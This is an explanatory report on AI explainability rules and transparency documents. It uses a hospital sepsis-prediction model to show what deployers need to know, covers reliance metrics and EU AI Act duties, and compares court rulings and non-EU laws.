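# Explainability Requirements for Deployed AI Systems and the Effect of Transparency Documents on Decisions

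## What does it mean for a deployer to understand an AI system?

Explainability requirements are legal or company rules that require the makers of AI systems to give other people enough information to use them sensibly. A hospital, bank or employer that runs an AI system often did not build it and may have no way to inspect it. Makers meet the requirements mostly with transparency documents, which are written accounts of a system for the organisations that use it, their staff or the public. Instructions for use, which EU law requires for certain systems, are one kind. A model card is a short structured document on a model's intended use, performance and limits. A system card is a longer report on how the maker tested a product and how the product behaved. Some systems also produce output explanations, which are accounts of why the system gave a particular result.

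All this material is meant to help deployers understand an AI system, but "understand" can mean several quite different things. The easiest way to separate them is to follow one purchase.

### One purchase, three decisions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. The second version, released in 2022, computes a score from 0 to 100 for every patient every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold, an alert appears in the patient's record. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the model by August 2025.

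Epic is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and places it on the market. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The nurse or doctor who sees the alert is the user. The patient is the affected person, someone the system helps to make decisions about. The patient may never learn that a score exists.

The hospital has to decide whether to buy the system, how to configure it, and whether to act on each alert. Different people make these decisions, months or years apart.

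Managers deciding whether to buy the model want to know how well its score separates patients who will develop sepsis from those who will not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. In a video meeting, Epic told outside researchers that the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, those researchers (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and found values from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. They call this consistent with Epic's numbers, but only one of the four sites fell inside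 Epic's range. Michigan was just below it, and the other two were above. A hospital therefore cannot tell from Epic's figures how well the model will perform on its own wards.

A good AUROC also doesn't establish that patients benefit. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths among patients flagged by a different alert in Northwest London hospitals. Such evidence is the most directly relevant to a purchase, though this result is specific to that alert and those hospitals.

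Configuring the model starts with choosing a threshold. Epic suggested 25 for a first evaluation and leaves the final choice to each health system (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). At the sites that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At 25, Michigan would have caught less than 60% of cases, while Emory would have caught more than 60% but with more false alarms. Deployers can also refit the model to their own past patients, as all four sites had done.

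A hospital can also mute the system for some hours after each alert to avoid overloading its staff. Wong and colleagues recommend this because they found that an eight-hour mute substantially cut the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same mute at a network of three hospitals around Boston, scoring each prediction separately. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance, although only the mute setting had changed and the model was the same. They attribute the drop to early false alarms silencing later, correct ones. They used the model without local refitting, so the exact figures may not carry over to a hospital that has refitted it.

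A nurse responding to an alert needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that turn out to be right. At the 60% threshold, it ranged from 13% at Michigan to 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four sites but a positive predictive value of only 20%, because sepsis was rarest among its patients. AUROC, the figure that would most impress a buyer, is therefore a poor guide to how likely an alert on the ward is to be right. The positive predictive value also depends on whether hospital stays or individual alerts are counted. Tuttle and colleagues found that 14.5% of flagged hospital stays involved sepsis, but that sepsis followed only about 4% of individual positive predictions within eight hours, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The lower figure is closer to the nurse's situation because a nurse meets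 alerts one at a time.

### Four overlapping words

Writers on AI have four common words for what the hospital is after, and they do not agree on how to use them.

In legal usage, *transparency* mostly means that the provider discloses information. Recital 72 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory paragraph reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists a system's "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance" among the information a deployer should receive. Computer scientists often use the word differently. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses it to mean understanding how a model works, and distinguishes three levels. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if the training procedure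 has known properties, such as a proof that it settles on a single solution. The Epic model combines many decision trees and uses 66 features of a patient's record. Excellent instructions could make it transparent in the legal sense, but it still wouldn't be simulatable.

*Interpretability* has the least settled meaning of the four terms. Lipton concluded that it had no agreed technical meaning and covered two separate ideas, transparency and after-the-fact explanations that do not examine the model's inner workings. A model's type does not determine how interpretable it is, since a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) describes a usage that limits the word to a model's internal operations, so a system could justify its outputs and still not be interpretable. *Teaching Responsible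 Data Science* (2019) instead defines it as the ability of a person or group to understand a model, and says that anyone who uses the term must specify the audience and purpose. The narrow sense, being able to follow a model's inner workings, is more useful here because the other terms cover the rest.

*Explainability* concerns the reasons behind what a system does. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets four conditions. The system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or process ("explanation"), the intended audience can understand them ("meaningful"), and they correctly reflect how the system reached its output ("explanation accuracy"). The system also operates only where its designers intended and when it is confident enough in its output ("knowledge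 limits").

*Understandability* here means only NIST's second condition, that a given reader grasps the material. A clear and persuasive account may still misdescribe what the model did, so researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects what actually caused the output. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. A sepsis alert can be right about the patient while the reasons on the screen are wrong about the model, or the reverse. There is also a trade-off between faithfulness and understandability, since an account detailed enough to be faithful may confuse a reader on the ward, and one that every reader can follow will leave things out.

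### What each decision requires

For a deployer, understanding an AI system can mean three kinds of knowledge: knowing how the model works inside, being able to predict what it will do, and knowing when not to trust it.

Nearly everyone in a hospital lacks full knowledge of how a model works inside, but a single fact about its workings can matter a great deal to a buyer. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards adds little information, and Wong and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for that version's poor results. Lipton retells a starker case, in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatics in the records did have a lower risk of death, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If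 a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care, asthmatics would have received less of it and the prediction would have become false. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those records reflect the same pattern of treatment.

A deployer can predict a system's behaviour without seeing how it works internally. A hospital can run the model silently, with the scores hidden from clinical staff, and count how many alerts it would have raised, how many would have been false and how early the true ones would have come. Tuttle and colleagues drew their data from such a silent period.

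To know when not to trust a model, a deployer needs to know which cases it gets wrong. Lipton observes that we may care as much about which cases a model gets right as about how many. Handing over control makes outcomes no worse if the model fails only where people fail too, but human supervision is still valuable if it fails on cases that people get right. The Epic model has a known weakness of this kind, since its scores are unreliable in the first hour of care, without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases arose in that period.

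To decide whether to buy a system, then, a hospital mainly needs to predict how the system will behave at its own site, and to know the few internal facts that would reveal a mismatch between the data and the intended use. These facts matter more when the hospital differs greatly from those where the system has been tested, because past results are then a weaker guide. Configuring the system requires the harder task of predicting how its behaviour will shift when a setting changes, and the muting example suggests that intuition is unreliable here. To act on an alert, a nurse needs to know the system's limits and its rate of false alarms, but doesn't need to know how tree ensembles work.

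Arguably, the nurse does need to know one thing about the system's inner workings, which is why it raised this particular alert. If the score rose because of a laboratory value that the nurse knows is wrong, an output explanation would expose the error. This is a good argument for faithful explanations, but whether people use explanations to catch errors has to be tested by experiment.

European lawmakers had similar aims. In the recital behind Article 13, the Act's rule on instructions for use, they expect deployers to be better placed to choose the right system, to know its intended and precluded uses, and to use it correctly. The recital contains less detail on how a document would achieve this.

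### From document to decision

Epic's guidelines do contain the warning about the first hour, so we can trace how it would reach people in a hospital and what would have to happen for it to change anything.

Information about an AI system must reach the right person in time. Guidance that arrives with the software is likely to go to the team that installs it, and a nurse who joins two years later may never receive a copy. The recipient must then read and understand it. A warning that a patient's score is unreliable in the first hour means that a low score is no reassurance, which is more dangerous to miss than the more natural reading, that a high score may be a false alarm. The information must also bear on a choice that the reader can make. A nurse can examine a patient again whatever the score but cannot change the hospital's threshold, so a table of thresholds is useful only to the committee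 that sets them. Finally, the reader must act on the information on a busy ward, perhaps against a local routine of waiting when the score is low.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so modest losses compound quickly. If each of the five steps succeeded four times in five, the warning would change about a third of the decisions it was meant to change (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These rates are invented, but they show how a true, relevant and well-written document can have little effect. A finding that a document had no effect is also hard to interpret on its own, because a failure at any step produces the same result. Sometimes a deployer can remove some of these steps. If the hospital has the software withhold scores until the blood count is back, one person has to understand the warning once, and nobody has to remember it at the bedside.

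A document can change decisions for the worse. A nurse might read and understand a document about a system's false alarms, then act on it by ignoring every alert. To distinguish this from an improvement, researchers need to measure appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

### Measuring reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, supplied the measure that much of the recent research uses. A person first decides alone, then sees the system's advice, then decides again. With a yes-or-no question this yields eight possible sequences. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the person's first judgement and the advice agree, since nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the system or on themselves. Two ratios summarise the rest:

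- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the advice, out of all cases in which the person was initially wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person rejects the advice, out of all cases in which the person was initially right and the advice was wrong.

Suppose that nurses judge a series of patients before and after seeing the system's verdict, and that the two disagree 30 times.

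| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Name of the outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 4 |

The nurses were wrong and the system was right in 20 cases. They switched to the system's answer in 14 of them, so relative AI reliance is 14/20 = 0.70. The nurses were right and the system was wrong in 10 cases. They kept their own answer in 6 of them, so relative self-reliance is 6/10 = 0.60. A perfect score on both measures is 1.

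Accuracy alone would hide most of this. The nurses ended with 20 correct decisions out of 30, but they would also have had 20 if they had followed the system every time, with ratios of 1.00 and 0. Counting cases where the nurses and the system agreed has the same problem. If we add 70 patients on whom both were right from the start, 90 decisions in 100 look appropriate, although the nurses are no better at spotting errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the older kind of count, which includes the agreements, and another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues.

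The two ratios have to be read together because an intervention can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people defer more, so they were more likely to adopt correct advice and less likely to resist wrong advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adapts the pair to advice from language models and adds a single summary figure, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. For the nurses, this is 0.70/0.40, or 1.75. The figure is convenient, but a person who ignored nearly all the advice, following 7% of the right advice and 4% of the wrong, would also score 1.75.

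These ratios are harder to obtain on a real ward than in a laboratory, partly because nurses do not normally record their own judgement before an alert appears. The absence of an alert also serves as advice. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, the other 40% get no timely alert, and a nurse who is reassured by that is over-relying on the system. It is also difficult to establish which patients were septic, because the standard definition counts a patient as septic only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, and alerts may influence those orders. These difficulties may help explain why 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used lay people or crowd workers.

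### Felt and tested understanding

It is much easier to ask people whether they trust a system, are satisfied with it, or feel that they understand it. But trust is an attitude, and it does not always match reliance, which is behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway because it is the best option available.

In their experiment, two hundred people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using AI advice that was wrong half the time. For one group, the system also highlighted the words behind its verdict. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance hardly differed (71.9% and 69.5%). Mean trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 in one group and 4.40 in the other, so measuring trust alone would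 have missed the possible effect on reliance.

Even when people's ratings of a system are correlated with their behaviour, the ratings predict behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on a system and how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. This correlation also doesn't measure whether they followed the advice appropriately, which matters more. The same study found that participants who consulted the underlying evidence reported lower reliance, and those who used the system's explanations reported higher reliance. High ratings may therefore come partly from the people who check least. People who are more willing to follow advice don't necessarily judge it better, either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made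 people follow advice more often, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

Ratings of understanding are also flawed because people cannot report what they do not know they have missed. The nurse who takes "unreliable" to mean only "prone to false alarms" will sincerely report having understood the warning. Lipton warned that explanations designed to satisfy subjective demands can end up plausible but misleading, and a provider that revises its documents until readers say they are happy runs the same risk.

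Tested understanding is the ability to answer questions that have right answers. For example, nurses could be asked how many of ten patients the system flags during their stay will develop sepsis (between one and three at the four sites), or what a low score means in the first hour, before the blood count is back (nothing). Someone who answers correctly may still make a bad decision at the bedside, so a test cannot replace the reliance ratios, but it can locate a failure. If nurses answer correctly and still trust low scores in the first hour, rewriting the document will not help, and the hospital should look at workload, routine or the software itself.

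## What does the law require providers and deployers to explain?

The EU AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed legal rules on explaining AI to the organisations that use it. These rules cover high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and border control. AI is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. A sepsis model sold in Europe would most likely be high-risk under Annex I, as a medical device. Which annex applies determines when the rules start and whether a patient can ask for an explanation.

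### What the instructions for use must contain

Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, first requires providers to design high-risk AI systems whose operation is transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The Act doesn't define "interpret". A hospital might interpret a sepsis score of 30 using good test data that shows what share of patients with that score developed sepsis. It might also want to know which laboratory values raised the score, which would require an explanation of that output. The rest of Article 13's opening paragraph favours the less demanding reading, under which test data can be enough. It requires enough transparency for providers and deployers to meet their other duties, none of which clearly requires a reason for every output.

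Paragraph 2 sets the quality standard for the instructions for use. The information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and also relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. Being complete makes it harder to be concise, and the Act leaves the provider to balance the two. Under Recital 72, in the version Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers should also consider what their target deployers can be expected to know and, where appropriate, include examples of limitations and forbidden uses. Each member state determines which languages its deployers can easily understand. Article 13 does not require providers to test the instructions on readers, so a provider can judge for itself whether they are comprehensible.

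Paragraph 3 lists the minimum contents. Every set of instructions must give:

- the provider's identity and the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy that deployers can expect, with the metrics used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it;
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse;
- any changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance;
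- the measures for human oversight;
- the hardware, maintenance and updates that the system needs.

For the sepsis model, this would make the warning about the first hour of care compulsory, because a missing blood count is a known circumstance that affects accuracy. The provider would not have to state the positive predictive value, the figure a nurse most needs, because providers choose the metrics and an AUROC would probably satisfy the requirement.

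The other items are conditional. Providers must report performance for specific groups of people and describe input or training data "when appropriate". They must describe how deployers can collect and read the system's logs "where relevant". They must also, "where applicable", give information that helps deployers interpret the output and describe the system's technical ability "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output".

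That last condition can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, a provider must describe an explanation feature only if the system has one. On a broader reading, explanation is "applicable" wherever a deployer could not otherwise interpret the output, so the design duty in paragraph 1 would oblige the provider to build the feature. The wording fits the narrow reading better, because paragraph 3 governs what a document contains, not what a system can do. But the narrow reading would, awkwardly, require the least description from providers of the most opaque systems. Article 13 also does not specify whether an output explanation must be faithful. The word "correct" in paragraph 2 applies to the instructions, so a provider could accurately describe a feature that displays plausible but wrong reasons.

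The instructions must "accompany" the system, so they could arrive after the hospital has signed the contract. For most Annex III systems, the provider must also upload them to a public EU database, where an employer comparing hiring tools could read them before buying. Medical devices that are high-risk through Annex I do not go into that database. When a deployer configures a system, the most important item in the instructions may be the list of planned changes. If the provider of a sepsis model has planned for local refitting and had it assessed, a hospital that refits the model remains a deployer. Otherwise, refitting could count as a substantial modification, and the hospital would take on a provider's duties, including writing the instructions.

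### How the instructions connect to other duties

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The lawmakers thus chose awareness as the remedy for over-reliance, but a nurse who is aware of automation bias can still follow a wrong alert.

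Article 26 gives the instructions legal force. Deployers must take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions, and must use them as the basis for monitoring the system. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If a sepsis model's instructions warn against relying on low scores in the first hour, the hospital has to organise its work around that warning. Each added warning moves some responsibility to the deployer, which gives providers a reason to warn too much. Following the instructions is not a complete defence, because a deployer with reason to think that the system is dangerous even when used as instructed must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

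Article 26 also requires two notices. Before employers start using a high-risk system at the workplace, they must tell workers and their representatives. Deployers of Annex III systems that make, or help make, decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. Neither notice has to describe how the system works.

Article 4, which covers training, used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The European Union weakened this duty in Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and need not guarantee "any specific level" in any individual. The regulation's recitals cite the burden on smaller firms. Article 26 still imposes the stricter requirement that high-risk systems have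 competent overseers, but deployers of ordinary chatbots have no comparable duty.

Article 86 gives affected persons the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The person must believe that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must also be based on the output of an Annex III system and have legal or similarly significant effects. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A refused borrower would qualify, but a patient whose treatment followed a sepsis score probably would not, because the model is high-risk as a medical device and hospital monitoring is not an Annex III use.

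The right also does not apply where other EU law already provides one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues in an opinion that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect, because EU data protection law has an equivalent right. Article 86 should matter most where a person makes the final decision with the system's help, because the data protection right covers only fully automated decisions. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must let consumers challenge a decision effectively. That requires more than telling them that the bank used a score and the score was low.

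Many systems now run on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that another company trained. Under Article 53, the model's provider must give the companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum: intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, licence, integration requirements, and the type and origin of the training data. The list does not include test results or error rates. Article 13 requires a company that builds a hiring tool on such a model to state the tool's accuracy, so the company will have to measure it. The employer who buys the tool has no right to the Annex XII information, because it goes to the company that built the tool.

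### What applies now, and what has to wait

Most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed the central ones.

| Provision | Who informs whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 (AI literacy) | Providers and deployers, their own staff | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 53 (general-purpose models) | Model provider, companies building on the model | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market at that date |
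| Article 50 (notices) | Providers and deployers, people who encounter AI or its content | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 (explanation of decisions) | Deployer, affected person | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26 (high-risk duties) | Provider, deployer; deployer, workers and affected persons | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |

Article 50 is the part the public is most likely to notice. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form. Providers with systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when using emotion recognition on them. These disclosures reveal that AI is present but not how well it works.

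Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, according to the online edition of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the Omnibus did not amend the article. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A borrower who invoked Article 86 today would be told that no system is yet high-risk in law.

Even after 2027, many deployers will have no right to Article 13 instructions. The rules apply to a system that was already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, a system counts as already on the market once the first unit of its type and model is. A provider that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the tool to new employers, with no additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same.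 Software changes often, so much will depend on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by a final deadline, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives as August 2030.

Article 13 might never apply in full to medical devices. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equivalent protection, and the Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. Medical device law has long required instructions for use, which overlaps with Article 13. The Commission will have to decide whether those older rules require the same information about accuracy and oversight.

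The Omnibus attributes the delay largely to late technical standards. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The first for high-risk AI, EN 18286, arrived in October 2026, according to the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. It covers quality management within the provider's organisation, not what the provider tells deployers. In May, CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, released a draft standard on logging for comment. Another draft, prEN 18229-3, seemed likely to cover Article 13. In March, the Serbian standards institute, ISS, listed its scope as "transparency and human oversight", but by September DIN, the German institute, was describing it as a standard on human oversight alone. In November, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency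 in how these standards are developed.

The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but the Act sets no deadline. When Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, reviewed the rules in August, even the guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still in draft. For now, a provider writing instructions has to decide for itself what "where applicable" means.

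### What a court says an explanation must convey

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in case C-203/22 on how much an explanation must contain under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The case began in Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the check had worked, but the information Dun & Bradstreet disclosed suggested good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

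In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because an ordinary person could not use either to contest the decision. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the outcome would have changed if their personal data had been different, for example that a higher income would have led to approval.

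This standard is more exact than the one in Article 13. The word "actually" in effect requires explanations to be faithful, and the rejection of bare formulas requires them to be understandable. The agency can use the court's suggested method without access to the model's inner workings, by changing one input and running the check again. However, many different changes might have reversed a refusal, and the company chooses which to mention. A customer who is told that 200 euros more income would have helped may never learn that a recent change of address had a larger effect.

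Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. National law cannot exclude access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision generally did. The court did not order full disclosure to the customer, so a company may still be able to keep its method from the customer, but the authority or court can check whether the explanation matches it.

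### Rules outside the EU

The United States has rules for particular uses, such as those requiring model cards in health records and audits of hiring tools in New York City. It also has a growing number of state laws, but no general equivalent of the AI Act. South Korea has a general statute.

| Rules | Who must tell whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender, applicant | The specific main reasons for a refusal | Notice within 30 days of a completed application |
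| California's rules on automated decisions | Business, consumer | Beforehand: purpose, how the system works, right to opt out. On request: the logic applied to that person and how the business used the output | Existing uses must comply by 1 January 2027; normally 45 days to answer a request |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Developer, deployer; deployer, consumer | To deployers: intended uses and known limits. To consumers: that the system is in use, then its role in an adverse decision | From 1 January 2027; before the decision, and within 30 days after an adverse one |
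| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI business, user | That the product uses high-impact or generative AI. For high-impact AI: the result, the main criteria and an overview of the training data | Since 22 January 2026; notice in advance |

The credit rule, which dates from the 1970s, is the oldest. It is also the strictest in one respect, because its official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender cannot simply tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score. It may send the reasons with the refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them within 60 days. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. An applicant might learn that "length of employment" was a reason without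 learning how long would have been enough. The American borrower receives the reasons more promptly than the Austrian customer, who could expect to be told more about what would have changed the result.

The California privacy agency's rules apply only when a system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it alongside other information and has the authority to change the decision. The GDPR right has a similar boundary. Both give companies a reason to add a human reviewer, and whether the rules apply then depends on whether that person really exercises judgement, which is hard to observe from outside. Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this problem by covering any decision taken "on the basis of" the output, whoever takes it.

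Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required deployers to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems every year, but it never took effect. The legislature postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that mainly requires notices and explanations. The new law covers systems that materially influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so a company is not automatically exempt because a person makes the decision. After an adverse decision, consumers can also ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the case. The legislature kept more of the duties to inform people than of the duties to prevent harm, probably because informing people costs businesses less.

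South Korean law requires an explanation only as far as is technically possible. This limit is more explicit than "where applicable" but has the same drawback, because a company that chooses an opaque model can use that opacity as an excuse. The fines are also small, up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes them.

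### When the party that must explain lacks the evidence

Jankov and Piernot (2026) argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that those required to give explanations under all these rules often cannot do so. A decision usually depends on a chain of models, data sources, software and business rules controlled by different companies. The deployer's records tend to show an AI service's inputs and outputs, but often omit the model version, the instructions the model received, the documents it retrieved and the thresholds in force. Providers also update or replace hosted models, so a bank that must explain in autumn why it refused a loan in spring may be unable to rerun the system it used.

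A misunderstanding about who should collect the evidence makes this worse. A consultant writing for IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that deployers of high-risk systems commonly treat this work as "the vendor's job". The claim rests on one consultant's clients, but it fits the Act, which places most documentation duties on providers.

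The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep those logs for at least six months. The retention duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. The Act specifies detailed log contents only for remote biometric identification, so other systems' logs could comply without recording every threshold or retrieved document. Someone who discovers the harm a year later may find that the logs have been deleted, although other laws may require a bank to keep its records for longer.

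Contracts are another remedy, and the Omnibus strengthened them. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Breaches can now lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specifies that its system must not be put to high-risk use. In Eduverse's copy of the consolidated text, a reservation for trade secrets applies to the original provider's duty but not to the written agreements with suppliers.

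All this information passes between companies that build systems. A bank that only uses a credit model is entitled to the instructions and the logs, and must negotiate for anything more before it signs the contract. A large bank may succeed, but a small employer buying a standard hiring tool probably will not, even though it owes job applicants the same explanation that the bank owes loan applicants.

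The Act partly avoids the problem by requiring little. A deployer can describe the role of the system and the main elements of a decision without knowing how the model works. For example, it can say that the score counted for half of the assessment and that the applicant's score was below the cut-off. If courts read "clear and meaningful" in Article 86 as the Court of Justice read "meaningful" in the GDPR, this kind of explanation will not be enough, and deployers will need to know what determined the score.

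In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023), the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The agency, which has the model and the data, must then explain the logic. This works because a credit agency holds personal data and produces one decisive number. It works less well when a bank combines a language model, a search tool and its own rules, because there may be no single company that knows why the system gave the answer it did.

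Regulators can obtain more information about an AI system than deployers can. The EU's AI Office can order access to the systems it directly supervises and explanations of them. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A deployer with doubts about such a system can file a complaint, which may lead to an investigation, but it has no right to see the findings beyond the decision the office publishes.

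## What do transparency documents tell a deployer, and what do they leave out?

The AI Act will not require providers of high-risk systems to give deployers information about them until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, providers largely decide what deployers can read about a system. The main documents fall into four kinds, each covering different information.

| Document | Question it answers | Decision it helps with most |
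|---|---|---|
| Model card | What is the model for, and how well does it work for different groups of people? | Whether to adopt the system |
| "Model Facts" label | When should staff here use the output, and when should they ignore it? | Whether to act on an output |
| System card | How did the model or product behave in tests before release? | Whether to adopt the system |
| Behaviour specification | How does the provider want the model to behave? | How to set the system up |

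### Model cards and clinical labels

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed the model card after researchers had found systematic biases in several commercial systems. Face recognition software, for example, made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, and these errors were discovered only once the software was in use. The card is one or two pages long and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Its main novelty was to report results by group and by combinations of groups, because an acceptable average can hide a high error rate among, say, older women.

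Two smaller items in the template matter a great deal to deployers. The section on intended use also lists out-of-scope uses that a reader might mistakenly try. Mitchell and colleagues based this list on warning labels for food and toys, and one of their examples warns against using a text model on very short passages. The metrics section gives the model's decision threshold. Article 13 requires instructions for use to cover human oversight and planned changes, but the template has no section for either, so even a complete model card would not meet that requirement.

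Clinicians needed something shorter and more practical. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a team that built a model to predict, at admission, which patients would die in hospital, so that doctors could discuss palliative care with them early. During planning, someone asked whether the model could also be used to decide who should go to intensive care. That could be unsafe, because the model had learned from patients who had already received intensive care if they needed it. Some of them may have looked low-risk only because that care had worked, as with the asthmatics in the pneumonia model.

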